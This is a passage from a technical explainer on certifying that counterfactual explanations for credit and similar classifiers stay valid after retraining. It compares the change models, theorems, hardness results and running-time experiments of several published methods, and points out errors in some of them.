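To score a counterfactual x′, one draws k points u₁, …, u_k around it from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s in every feature. The Stability score is:

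R(x′) = (1/k) Σ [f(uᵢ) − γ‖x′ − uᵢ‖₂]

The first term rewards a counterfactual whose whole neighbourhood has high outputs. The second subtracts the most by which any changed model's output could differ between uᵢ and x′. If γ₀ is the base model's own Lipschitz constant, the theorem guarantees that

F(x′) ≥ R(x′) − ε

with probability at least

1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ₀ + γ)²s²)).

If R(x′) − ε is at least 0.5, the changed model therefore approves the counterfactual with at least this probability. The proof has three steps:

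1. By the Lipschitz condition, F(x′) is at least F(uᵢ) − γ‖x′ − uᵢ‖₂ for every sampled point, and so also for the average over the points.
2. For any one changed model, the average of f(uᵢ) − F(uᵢ) over the sample is close to its expected value. A standard inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian variables limits the probability of a large deviation, and this probability falls exponentially as k grows.
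3. That expected value may not be zero for a particular changed model, even if it is zero on average over all of them. The theorem therefore assumes that it is smaller than some ε′ for every possible changed model, and requires ε to be more than 2ε′.

Step 3 assumes that every possible changed model has nearly the same average output as the base model in the neighbourhood of the counterfactual. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is not part of the definition of naturally-occurring change.

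In the nine-parameter network from the first section, the counterfactual [2.5, 2] has an output of 0.622. Its Stability score is about 0.572 with s = 0.1 and γ = 0.4. With ε = 0.07 and 1,000 sampled points, the theorem guarantees an output just above 0.5, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Yet when all nine parameters move by 0.05 against the applicant, the output falls to 0.42. The theorem doesn't cover this changed model, even though it satisfies the Lipschitz condition, because its outputs near the counterfactual are about 0.2 lower than the base model's and the theorem allows an average difference of at most 0.035.

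The tiny failure probability comes only from the choice of sampled points. It disappears with a large enough sample, and the conclusion then holds for every changed model that meets the assumption, so the theorem is in effect a worst-case guarantee over models whose predictions near x′ stay close to the base model's. The proof does not use the variance ν.

Sampling closer to the counterfactual, with a smaller s, improves both the score's distance penalty and the probability bound. But as s approaches zero, the extra assumption becomes that no changed model's output at x′ differs from f(x′) by more than ε′, which is practically the conclusion to be proved.

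A larger s is also a problem when there are many features, because the average distance to a sampled point grows with the square root of their number. Hamman and colleagues use s = 0.1 and describe their home-equity credit data (HELOC) as having 40 features, which gives an average distance of about 0.63. Even if the base model's outputs around the counterfactual were all 1, the score could exceed 0.5 only if γ were below 0.8. The constant γ must also hold for future models, and Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unknown.

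### The practical test and the T-Rex algorithms

For this reason, their algorithms replace the unknown term γ‖x′ − uᵢ‖₂ with the difference that the base model actually shows:

R̂(x′) = (1/k) Σ [f(uᵢ) − |f(x′) − f(uᵢ)|]

A counterfactual passes the practical test if R̂(x′) is at least a chosen threshold τ. A sampled point with a higher output than x′ contributes f(x′) to the score, and one with a lower output contributes f(x′) minus twice the shortfall. The score is therefore f(x′) minus twice the average shortfall. A counterfactual with an output of 0.9 in a steep region, where the average shortfall is 0.15, scores 0.60, the same as one with an output of 0.64 in a flatter region, where the average shortfall is 0.02.

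This version needs only the base model, but it loses the guarantee, as Hamman and colleagues state in their discussion. It is also much more lenient. Where the output is roughly linear, the relaxed penalty is about 0.8s times the slope, regardless of the number of features. With 40 features, the original penalty is about 6.3sγ, which would be about eight times as large even if γ only equaled the local slope.

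Two search algorithms use the relaxed score R̂. T-Rex:I starts from a counterfactual produced by any other method and moves it by gradient ascent on R̂ until R̂ reaches τ or the step limit is reached. The pseudocode then returns the latest point, even if its score is still below τ. T-Rex:NN goes through the nearest training records that the base model assigns to the desired class and returns the first one whose score reaches τ.

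Hamman and colleagues tested both on networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. For each dataset they trained 50 new models from other random seeds, and 50 more from other seeds with 1% of the training data left out. The next table gives the average 1-norm distance from the original input, followed by the validity on models with new seeds. SNS is the search method of Black and colleagues.

| Method | HELOC | German credit | Fetal heart recordings |
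|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0.40 / 38.8% | 1.42 / 58.8% | 0.21 / 74.6% |
| T-Rex:I | 1.02 / 98.2% | 4.81 / 98.0% | 1.11 / 100% |
| SNS | 1.20 / 98.0% | 5.71 / 97.5% | 3.34 / 100% |
| ROAR | 1.69 / 92.6% | 7.63 / 96.3% | 3.68 / 98.7% |
| Nearest approved record | 1.91 / 51.1% | 7.05 / 95.3% | 0.39 / 70.5% |
| T-Rex:NN | 2.50 / 84.0% | 10.13 / 100% | 2.22 / 100% |

T-Rex:I matched the validity of SNS with smaller changes on all three datasets, most clearly on the heart recordings. These results don't test the theorem, because the experimenters chose τ to give high validity and used the score that has no guarantee. T-Rex:NN returns real records, but these were not always typical. On the heart recordings, its average LOF score was −0.33 on the scale from −1 to +1, so about two thirds of the records it returned were outliers. The paper still describes its counterfactuals as guaranteed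 to be realistic because they come from the data.

### Do retrained predictions average to the old ones?

The first condition is doubtful even when only the random seed changes. The base model was trained with one seed, so its output at a given input is usually somewhat above or below the average over all seeds. Searching for the nearest counterfactual makes this worse, because the search picks the closest input that this particular model classifies favorably, and a typical model may not classify that input the same way.

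In experiments by Hamman and colleagues, the nearest counterfactuals by 2-norm distance were valid on only 13.5% of reseeded models for HELOC, 26.6% for German credit and 19.7% for the heart recordings. These counterfactuals by definition lie at about the threshold of 0.5, so if the new outputs were spread evenly around 0.5, about half of the models should have approved. A lower average output is the more natural explanation, but the figures do not refute the condition, because a skewed distribution could average 0.5 with fewer approvals. The 1-norm results in the table are less one-sided.

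There is no reason to expect the condition to hold when the data have shifted. Suppose 60% of past borrowers with the counterfactual's features repaid their loans, and a recession lowers this to 45%. A well-calibrated model trained on the old records outputs about 0.60. Models retrained on the new records give outputs scattered around 0.45, or around 0.525 if the bank trains on equal numbers of old and new records. New seeds and resampling explain the scatter but can't move its centre back to 0.60. A bank retrains on newer data because it expects some predictions to change systematically, and the first condition excludes such changes.

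### Changes aimed at one counterfactual

Hamman and colleagues also prove that a targeted change to the model can invalidate any counterfactual. Given a model f and a counterfactual x′, one can construct a similar model that has the same output as f almost everywhere but outputs 1 − f(x′) at or around x′. The new model may make the same decision as f on every training record, so its accuracy and average agreement with f would not reveal the change.

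The theorem does not define "similar" numerically, and the Lipschitz condition limits how narrowly the construction can target a counterfactual. If a changed model agrees with the base model everywhere except within a distance r of x′, its output at x′ is at least f(x′) − (γ₀ + γ)r, so invalidating the counterfactual with a smaller r requires a steeper model. For [2.5, 2] in the nine-parameter network, with the constants used above, a targeted model would have to change predictions at some points at least 0.16 away from the counterfactual to invalidate it.

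Targeted changes can occur without malicious intent. If applicants who followed the bank's advice defaulted more often than expected, retraining on their records would lower the output at exactly those inputs. A worst-case certificate for a weight box covers even a targeted change if the new weights stay inside the box.

### Generally-occurring model change

*Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Xu and Wu, 2024) relaxes the condition that the average prediction stays the same. It measures the difference between two models as the root mean square of F(x) − f(x) over the data distribution. A change is generally occurring if the expected difference is at most D, large differences are as rare as they would be for a Gaussian variable with standard deviation b, and the same Lipschitz condition holds. The changed models' predictions may therefore be systematically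 higher or lower than the base model's, as long as the difference is not too large on average.

Every naturally-occurring change meets the new expectation condition, with D equal to the square root of ν. Xu and Wu also drop the assumption about ε′ and allow sampling from distributions other than a Gaussian. For any positive ε and ℓ, they prove that

F(x′) ≥ R(x′) − ε − (D + ℓb)κ

with probability at least

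1 − 2exp(−kε²/2) − exp(−ℓ²/2).

Here κ measures how concentrated the sampled points are compared with the data. It equals 1 if the sampled points follow the data distribution and is larger otherwise. κ accounts for the possibility that a changed model could differ from the original only around one counterfactual, since the new conditions limit only an average over the whole population.

This generality can make the guarantee very weak. Suppose that ten features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the points sampled around the counterfactual have a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring the edges, κ is then about 180. An average difference of just 0.01 between the models would lower the guaranteed output by 1.8, which is more than the entire output range of 0 to 1. Sampling more widely reduces κ but increases the distance penalty inside R(x′). If the sampled points include values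 that never occur in the data, such as a fractional number of jobs, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee. Xu and Wu list a better understanding of κ as future work.

They also treat a case in which part of the training data changes. Two runs start from the same initial weights and take one gradient step per record, but r of the n records differ. Since the second run produces one definite model, its average output is simply its output, and the condition for naturally-occurring change would allow no difference at all. For a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, Xu and Wu bound the difference as follows:

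- A step on a shared record cannot move the two sets of weights further apart, provided that the step is small enough.
- A step on a differing record adds at most 2L times the step size to the distance between them, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights.
- A bound on the weight difference gives a bound on the difference in loss, and this in turn gives a bound on the difference in output.

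The proof therefore uses a weight bound as an intermediate step, although it was meant to avoid one, but here the radius follows from a description of the retraining. For a logistic regression whose inputs and weight vectors have a Euclidean length of at most 1, replacing ten records at a step size of 0.01 moves the weights by at most 0.146 in the 2-norm. Using the loss to bound the resulting change in the model's score gives 0.40. Going directly from weights to outputs gives a tighter bound. The margin changes by at most 0.146, and because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, the output changes by at most 0.037. The convexity assumption excludes neural networks with hidden layers.

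### Neither kind of change contains the other

Marzari and colleagues prove that a weight box can contain changes that are not naturally occurring, and that naturally occurring changes can fall outside the box. A Stability guarantee therefore does not necessarily cover the box, and one may still need a separate certificate.

Their first example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. At the counterfactual [1, 0.8], the base model's output is:

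max(0, x₁) − max(0, 0.6x₂) = 1 − 0.48 = 0.52

They draw all six weights uniformly from a box of radius 0.3. The ReLU cuts off the second unit's negative values, so the average output differs from 0.52. The paper gives the average as greater than 0.52, but it is about 0.5199. The proof still stands, because the first condition of Hamman and colleagues fails whether the average is above or below 0.52. However, a difference of 0.0001 has no practical importance. A better example would be retraining that always shifted the nine-parameter network's weights by 0.05 against the applicant, since the weights stay in a small box but the average output at [2.5, 2] falls from 0.62 to 0.42.

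The example in the other direction is a model with one input and one parameter θ:

f(x) = max(0, 0.5 − max(0, x − θ))

If θ is the largest input in the dataset, the output is 0.5 on every record and stays at 0.5 however much θ increases, so no finite box contains all the changed models. Strictly, this example does not meet the definition, which requires the average output to stay the same at every input. If θ rises from 1 to 2, for instance, the output at 1.3 rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A valid example is to multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, which moves the weights a long way without changing any output.

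Marzari and colleagues also measured how often the two definitions disagree. They trained networks with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units on data on credit risk, spam emails and the popularity of news articles. For ten counterfactuals per dataset, they drew up to 10,000 random models from weight boxes and tested whether the models' average output equalled the base model's. For samples of 10,000 models, the table gives the average difference in output, followed by the share of counterfactuals for which a t-test rejected equality.

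| Radius | Credit | Spam | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.022 / 90% | 0.017 / 70% | 0.033 / 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.047 / 100% | 0.035 / 100% | 0.063 / 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.086 / 100% | 0.064 / 100% | 0.141 / 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.140 / 90% | 0.087 / 100% | 0.173 / 100% |

The size of the differences is better evidence than the rejection rates, since a test on 10,000 models can detect differences far too small to change a decision. At a radius of 0.05 the differences are mostly a minor problem, but at 0.3 they could turn an output of 0.6 into a refusal. However, the experiment draws models uniformly from a box, so it doesn't show whether actual retraining preserves the average.

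Marzari and colleagues conclude that weight boxes need their own probabilistic certificate, which APΔS is designed to provide. A bank can't present a Stability guarantee as a certificate for a weight box, or the other way round.

### A limit on the change in a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian classifier has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights, and it averages its output over that distribution. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, define the change set by how far the posterior moves when new data arrive, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old posterior to the new one. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. Their method, PSCE, searches for counterfactuals with a high average output and a low variance across the posterior. A second trained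 model guides the search towards inputs that resemble real data.

If q is the average output at the counterfactual before the update, the average afterwards is at least:

q − 2√(KL/2)

The proof uses the fact that the average output can change by at most the total absolute difference between the two posterior densities, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by 2√(KL/2). If q is 0.95, the counterfactual keeps an average output of at least 0.5 as long as the divergence is at most about 0.101. This bound is twice as large as necessary, although Duell and Fan call it tight. Because outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average can change by at most √(KL/2), which raises the permitted divergence to 0.405.

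Under a second theorem, the variance after the update is at most the old variance plus 6√(KL/2). A quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so this bound is trivial once the KL divergence exceeds about 0.0035.

The weakest assumption is that the divergence will be small, because nobody knows it before the update. The bank could calculate the divergence afterwards, but by then it could simply run the new model on the counterfactual. The assumption is also a kind of weight bound. If the posterior is Gaussian, with independent weights that each have standard deviation v, and the update moves only the means, then the largest fall the guarantee allows, 2√(KL/2), equals the 2-norm of the movement divided by v. In a network with 10,000 weights, moving each mean by only 1% of its standard deviation raises this limit to 1, at which point nothing is guaranteed.

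Duell and Fan kept the movement very small in their tests. They first trained on 95% of a breast cancer dataset and then added 1% at a time, adjusting only the final layer at a learning rate of 0.00001. The estimated divergences were between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The bound held in all five updates, guaranteeing average outputs of 0.969 to 0.983, while the actual averages were at least 0.997. They report that a meaningful bound requires a small learning rate, which rules out retraining from scratch and probably much incremental retraining.

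The search only penalises a low average output or a high variance, so it can return a counterfactual that fails these requirements. On the breast cancer data, 86.8% of PSCE's counterfactuals were valid on the original Bayesian network. A bank would need to check each counterfactual before relying on the theorem.

### An ellipsoid of models with similar loss

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains all models whose training loss is within a tolerance ρ of the lowest possible loss. If retraining always finds a good model for the same data, this set is a natural change set, but its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute.

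ElliCE approximates it by an ellipsoid. Let θ̂ be the weights of a linear base model that minimises the loss, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂. The Hessian describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Since the loss has no slope at its minimum, moving the weights to θ raises it by about half of (θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂). The ellipsoid contains the weights for which this estimate is at most ρ:

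½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ

The lowest margin in this set has an exact formula:

θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ρ · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

The derivation rescales the weight changes by the square root of H, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √(2ρ). The margin is still linear in the rescaled changes, so it falls fastest in one direction, and the worst model lies where that direction meets the surface of the ball. Because this model belongs to the set, the check is sound and complete for the ellipsoid. It certifies x′ exactly when the formula gives at least zero.

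The ellipsoid's shape matters most when features are correlated. Suppose two features usually occur together, the Hessian is 0.06 on the diagonal and 0.05 off it, and ρ is 0.0005. If one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, the effects nearly cancel on the training data, so the ellipsoid is long in that direction. The margin can fall by at most 0.135 for an input with both features equal to 1. It can fall by up to 0.234 for an input with only the first feature, because the data only weakly constrain how the weight is split between the two. With a weight box of radius 0.1 and no bias, the order is reversed, and the margin can fall by at most 0.2 for the first input and 0.1 for the second.

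Turbal and colleagues define the loss as an average over n training records, but their formula for H is the Hessian of the sum, so it omits a factor of 1/n. A bank that used the printed formula with a tolerance for the average loss would get too small an ellipsoid. With 1,000 records and little regularisation, the ellipsoid would be about 32 times too narrow, and some certificates would be false.

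Even with the right Hessian, the guarantee covers the ellipsoid, not the Rashomon set. The two are the same for linear models with squared error. For logistic loss, the curvature falls as predictions become more confident, so the Rashomon set can extend beyond the ellipsoid in some directions.

The weakest assumption is much stronger for neural networks than for linear models. ElliCE treats the last hidden layer's outputs as the features of a linear model and lets only the final layer's weights vary. The theorem then holds for every network in the ellipsoid, but these networks all share the same earlier layers, which ordinary retraining also changes. For a linear model, the main weakness is that the tolerance is measured on the old data. After a recession, the best model for the new records may fit the old ones badly and lie far outside the set.

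### A set of possible data shifts

The remaining approach limits how far the data can shift. Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts*, use a Wasserstein ball as the change set. The ball contains every data distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the current one. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance that the records of the first must move to turn it into the second.

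The distance is 0.05 whether every applicant's rescaled income falls by 0.05 or 5% of applicants see theirs fall by 1 while the rest stay the same. The ball therefore allows both shifts, although they may affect the retrained model very differently. A recession that changes who repays but not who applies counts as a shift only if the distance also includes the outcomes.

Zhao and colleagues use a linearised description of these shifts to draw random examples and estimate the probability that a counterfactual stays valid, so the guarantee is statistical. As with APΔS, its weakest assumption is that real shifts follow the distribution the method samples from. Zhao and colleagues report higher validity and smaller changes to the input than with conventional weight bounds.

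They describe their framework as "equivalent in spirit" to bounding the weights, but a bank can choose its tolerance more easily than a weight bound. It can measure the distance between last year's applicants and this year's without training a model, and lending experts can judge whether a given fall in incomes is likely. A tolerance based on calm years would still be too small for the first year of a recession.

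## How certification scales with network size

An exact worst-case check must cover every on-off pattern of the hidden units that some model in the weight box can produce, and each extra unit can double the number of patterns. Marzari and colleagues proved that finding a model in the box that overturns a given counterfactual is NP-complete, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general.

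A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here a proposed solution is a list of changed weights, and running the changed model once shows whether it refuses the applicant. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

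The bank wants to establish that no such model exists, which is a coNP-complete problem. One failing model is a short proof that a counterfactual is not robust, but for some networks robustness has no equally short proof unless NP and coNP are the same class. The papers often mislabel the problem as NP-complete. The 2024 abstract does this for computing robustness and the preprint of the journal version for verifying Δ-robustness, and Jiang and colleagues repeat the label, although the body of the 2024 paper is correct. The error makes little practical difference, because a fast algorithm for either question would also answer the other.

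### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. For any such formula, Marzari and colleagues construct a network, an input and a radius δ, such that some model in the weight box refuses the input exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The construction has four parts:

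1. Each variable has a unit with an output between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A constant input of 1 passes through a weight between −δ and δ, then a ReLU, then a weight of at most 1/δ. Setting the first weight to 0 gives false, and setting both weights to their maximum gives true.
2. A group of units tests whether each value is binary. Its output exceeds 1 − δ only if the value is within δ of 0 or 1.
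3. For each clause, one unit computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three values, and the next unit subtracts the result from 1. The clause scores 1 if at least one of its values is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. For "not x₃", an extra unit first subtracts the variable's value from 1.
4. The last unit computes max(0, n + m + ½ − δ − B − C), where n is the number of variables, m the number of clauses, B the sum of the binary tests and C the sum of the clause scores. This falls below the threshold of ½ only if every test and every clause scores close to 1.

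Suppose the formula is the single clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", with δ = 1/12 and the weights in the testing parts fixed at 1 and −1. When all three variables are false, B is 3 and C is 0, so the output is 1.42 and the model approves. Making x₁ true raises C to 1 and lowers the output to 0.42, so the model refuses. Setting x₁ and x₂ both to 0.5 also satisfies the clause arithmetically, but both values fail the binary test, and the output is 0.58, which is still an approval.

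The box allows every weight to change, including those in the testing parts. Marzari and colleagues show that for δ up to 1/12, these changes are too small to make a false clause count as true. They also need the base model to approve the input. The base model lies at the centre of the box, where every variable is false, so they use only formulas that this assignment fails to satisfy. Any formula can be put in this form by adding one variable and a clause that requires it to be true.

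The longest path through the network contains seven weights, however long the formula is, so extra width is enough to make the problem hard. The problem is easy for a network with one hidden layer and one output, since interval arithmetic gives its exact lowest margin.

The preprint extends the result to the naturally-occurring changes defined by Hamman and colleagues, but the proof has a gap. The proof requires the average output over the box to equal the base model's output, and it calculates that average by giving each ReLU its average input. But a ReLU's average output can be higher than its output at the average input. For instance, the first ReLU in each clause unit is zero at the average input but positive for models in which all three values are small.

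### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

Marzari and colleagues' theorem on exact robustness concerns the hardest networks, whose weights are chosen to encode a logic puzzle. A network trained on loan records need not resemble these, so their claim that the result "rules out the existence of practical algorithms" for exact robustness is too strong.

The hardness result describes how running time grows with network size, so it does not determine the running time at any particular size. With 20 undecided units, there are about a million on-off patterns, few enough for a computer to try them all. The result also applies only to methods that always give the exact answer. Interval arithmetic is inexact, but it is fast on every network and certifies any counterfactual whose margin is wide enough to allow for its overestimates.

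Calculating the exact share of the box that approves a counterfactual is also NP-hard. Sampling avoids both hardness results because it allows a small share of models to fail. In the networks built for the proof, that share is tiny. A refusal requires every variable to be within δ of 0 or 1. With δ = 1/12, a random model meets this condition for a given variable less than 60% of the time, so with 50 variables, fewer than one model in 100 billion meets it for all of them. A sample of 1,378 models would almost never contain a refusal, so APΔS would correctly certify the counterfactual whether or not the formula had a solution.

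### How long exact checks take

Jiang and colleagues' 2024 experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units. The table gives the time in seconds to find counterfactuals for 20 inputs at a radius of 0.02 and at a larger radius, which ranged from about 0.04 on HELOC to 0.091 on Give Me Some Credit. The version of RNCE timed here checks training records on demand and omits the line search.

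| Dataset | Records | Features | MILP wrapper | RNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,832 | 13 | 19 → 37 | 16 → 218 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 7 | 2.4 → 9.2 | 4.1 → 48 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 115,527 | 10 | 1.3 → 2.8 | 3.4 → 163 |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 21 | 13 → 19 | 33 → 671 |

At the smaller radius, the wrapper's times were similar to those of ROAR, which took 2 to 20 seconds and gives no certificate. The slowest certified method was the wrapper around Proto, which took 1,469 to 1,920 seconds at the larger radius, but Proto took about 600 seconds even without a robustness check.

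The total time depends on how many checks a search makes and how long each one takes. A larger radius increases the number of checks, especially for RNCE, which must reject every nearer record before it reaches one that passes. On HELOC, none of the nearest approved records was Δ-robust at either radius, and the average distance to the record that RNCE returned rose from 0.083 to 0.150. A large dataset can also give RNCE more records to reject. The wrapper doesn't search the data, so its times rose by a factor of at most four, while RNCE's rose by a factor of 12 to 47.

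A larger radius can also slow each check, because wider weight intervals leave more units for the solver to decide.

Jiang and colleagues report that extra features make each program larger. They probably also increase the number of checks, because each non-zero feature adds a first-layer weight that can change to the applicant's disadvantage. This may be why RNCE was slowest on HELOC, which has 21 features but fewer than 10,000 records.

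Some of this time is avoidable. For logistic regression on HELOC, RNCE took 28 seconds for 20 inputs at a radius of 0.07, although a formula gives a linear model's lowest margin without a solver. For neural networks, much of the work is repeated because the search for each input checks many of the same records. For the roughly 2,000 refused inputs in the HELOC training data, checking records on demand took 1,052 seconds. Checking every record once in advance took 44 seconds, and all the lookups then took 0.01 seconds in total. On Give Me Some Credit, which has only about 700 refused inputs but far more records, checking in advance was slower, taking 268 seconds compared with 42 on demand.

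### Exact and sampled checks on the same machine

Running times reported in different papers depend on the machines and code used. Kostrzewa and Zięba timed several methods on one MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro processor, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. They gave each method 3,093 requests for a counterfactual.

| Method | Mean time (s) | Median time (s) | Work outside the timed request |
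|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 3.9 | 2.6 | Estimating the radius |
| RNCE | 0.26 | 0.0007 | None |
| BetaRCE | 0.020 | 0.016 | Training 32 models per base model |
| ROAR | 0.086 | 0.074 | Tuning its settings on validation data |

RNCE's mean is much higher than its median because the first request for each of the 20 base models also built the store of certified records, while later requests only looked records up in it. The mean implies that building the store took about 40 seconds per base model, or 20 milliseconds per training record.

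With 32 units in the second layer, a check could involve up to four billion on-off patterns, but it took only milliseconds. The radius was 0.005, much smaller than in the 2024 study, so most units probably had a fixed sign. The benchmark therefore does not show how long the exact check would take on these networks at a radius of 0.09.

APΔS was slower than RNCE on these small networks, even though its running time grows slowly with network size. It keeps no store of certified records, so it has to test each new candidate on 1,378 perturbed models. Across all the requests, APΔS took about 3.4 hours, while RNCE took 14 minutes, including the time to build its stores. APΔS reached the 30-second limit on 43 requests and returned nothing for them. The comparison is not quite fair to APΔS because its radii were larger, at 0.007 to 0.05.

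BetaRCE's short times don't include training the 32 models, which takes most of the computation. The bank must also replace these models when it changes the base model or the kind of retraining it wants to cover.

### Sampling on tabular transformers

For the journal version, Marzari and colleagues applied APΔS to TabNet, which they describe as a tabular transformer. TabNet processes tabular data in steps and uses learned attention masks to choose the features for each step. The team took candidates from the nearest training records because generating them with a MILP would not scale to a network of this size. The next table compares TabNet with the small networks from their other experiments. Each cell lists the small network's number first and TabNet's second.

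| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy | Mean radius | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 81 / 30,992 | 79% / 82% | 0.32 / 0.48 | 0.01 / 5.2 |
| Air pollution (no2) | 145 / 30,676 | 64% / 68% | 0.11 / 0.35 | 0.008 / 9.2 |
| SBA loans | 199 / 30,992 | 99% / 100% | 0.53 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 10.3 |
| German credit | 371 / 40,946 | 74% / 74% | 0.34 / 1.8 | 0.01 / 11.3 |

Marzari and colleagues describe this growth in time as linear, but the table doesn't support that. On German credit, a network with 110 times as many parameters took about 1,100 times as long, though the two architectures are so different that the ratio means little. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they trained four TabNets with between 30,834 and 126,066 parameters on the diabetes data and generated 50 counterfactuals for each. The average time rose roughly linearly with the number of parameters,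 as expected, since each perturbed copy needs one random number per parameter. A single test of the largest network draws about 174 million random numbers.

The average radius of 1.8 on German credit is hard to believe. Random changes of that size would far exceed most trained weights, and the resulting nearly random networks should disagree about an applicant. The radius would make more sense if the perturbation left out some of the parameters, or if a few extreme values dominated the average.

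The guarantee from a sampling-based certificate also weakens as the network grows. In the linear example from the section on sampling, a counterfactual for a model with 126,066 parameters would have an even chance of passing the sampling test with about 0.5% of the margin that a worst-case certificate requires.

TabNet was at most four percentage points more accurate than networks with a few hundred parameters or fewer. For data like these, a bank could choose a network small enough for an exact check and lose little accuracy.

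The next table summarises the costs and gives the largest network in the experiments for each approach.

| Approach | Work per test | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| MILP | One binary variable per hidden unit, with exponential time in the worst case | Two layers of 32 units, about 2,100 parameters, at a radius of 0.005 |
| APΔS | 1,378 forward passes, each one run of a perturbed model | TabNet with 126,066 parameters |
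| BetaRCE | 32 forward passes, after 32 training runs | Up to five layers of 256 units, over 260,000 parameters |

The sizes for BetaRCE come from the range of architectures that Stępka and colleagues allowed for the retrained models. Their method doesn't use a model's internals, so the practical limit is how many training runs the bank can carry out.

### Faster sound bounds

A bank that wants a worst-case certificate for a larger network needs a bound that takes less computation than a MILP and is tighter than interval arithmetic. There are several candidates in research on weight changes outside the counterfactual literature. In *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai, Hsu and colleagues bound how far the gap between a network's two highest class scores can fall when every weight in a layer can move by a fixed amount. For a change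 in one layer, the bound multiplies the size of the change by norms of all later weight matrices. This takes little computation, but *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes the resulting bounds for several layers as pessimistic.

The small two-hidden-layer network from the section on interval arithmetic shows why. Its margin is 1.5h − h, where h is the first hidden unit. If only the weight into h can change, and by at most 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 0.05, but interval arithmetic allows a fall of 0.25. Multiplying norms, with the largest absolute row sum as the norm of each matrix, gives a bound of 0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.3. Each further layer multiplies such a bound by another norm, so it can quickly become useless in a deep network.

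*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* derives the smallest weight change that can alter a prediction, using a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. If the margin can fall by at most L per unit of weight change, no change smaller than the margin divided by L can overturn the decision. The paper also describes 2020 work by Weng and colleagues, who compute regions of weights within which a prediction cannot change.

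Such bounds need almost no adaptation for counterfactuals, since a counterfactual is a fixed input whose class must stay the same. Jiang and colleagues cite the papers from 2020 and 2021 as related work but base their own check on a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

Meyer and colleagues use linear bound propagation both to train VeriTraCER and to certify its counterfactual explanations. They need bounds that are fast enough to recompute at every training step. Their tightest bounds, however, do not cover the whole weight box.

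Branch and bound can also tighten a bound. It splits a problem into parts, bounds each one, and splits again only where the answer is still unclear. MILP solvers generally work this way, splitting on whether a hidden unit is on or off. Marzari and colleagues split the weight intervals instead when they checked APΔS on a network with four weights. Halving every interval once gives 16 boxes for that network, but about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for the 81-parameter diabetes network. Splitting on hidden units is more promising because a network has far fewer units than weights, and linear bounds could replace the solver's slower calculation for each part.

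A bank could also save time without losing exactness by running the faster checks first. Interval arithmetic or linear bounds would certify the clear cases, and a quick search for a failing model would rule out many of the others, since one failing model is enough to reject a counterfactual. Only the remaining counterfactuals would need the solver. RNCE would benefit most when it builds its store, because it then has to check every record in the training data.

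## How far weights move when a model is retrained

A faster check helps the applicant only if the bank's next model lies inside the weight box. Published experiments rarely set the box's radius by measuring how far retraining moves the weights, and that distance is a poor guide to how much a model's decisions have changed.

### Same decisions, distant weights

Swapping the two hidden units of the nine-parameter network from the first section does not change its margin, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). But it moves the weights a distance of 2 in the infinity norm, because the output weights of 1 and −1 change places.

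Scaling can move the weights even further. If we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the two effects cancel, but one incoming weight has changed from 1 to 10, a distance of 9. Larger factors give larger distances without limit.

Conversely, a tiny change in the weights can overturn a counterfactual close to the boundary. For an input [a, b] with no negative entries, the lowest margin in a box of small radius δ is:

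(a − b) − 3δ(a + b + 1)

For [2.1, 2] this is 0.1 − 15.3δ, which falls below zero once δ exceeds about 0.0065.

| Change to the base model | Infinity norm | Margin of [2.1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two hidden units | 2 | 0.1 |
| Scale the first hidden unit by 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Move all nine parameters by 0.007 against the applicant | 0.007 | −0.007 |

The box would need a radius of 2 to include the swapped copy, but by the formula, no input without negative entries passes once the radius δ reaches 1/3, however large a change the bank recommends. Because of examples like these, Hamman and colleagues define "naturally-occurring model change", which limits the change in predictions instead of the change in weights.

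### Matching the units before measuring

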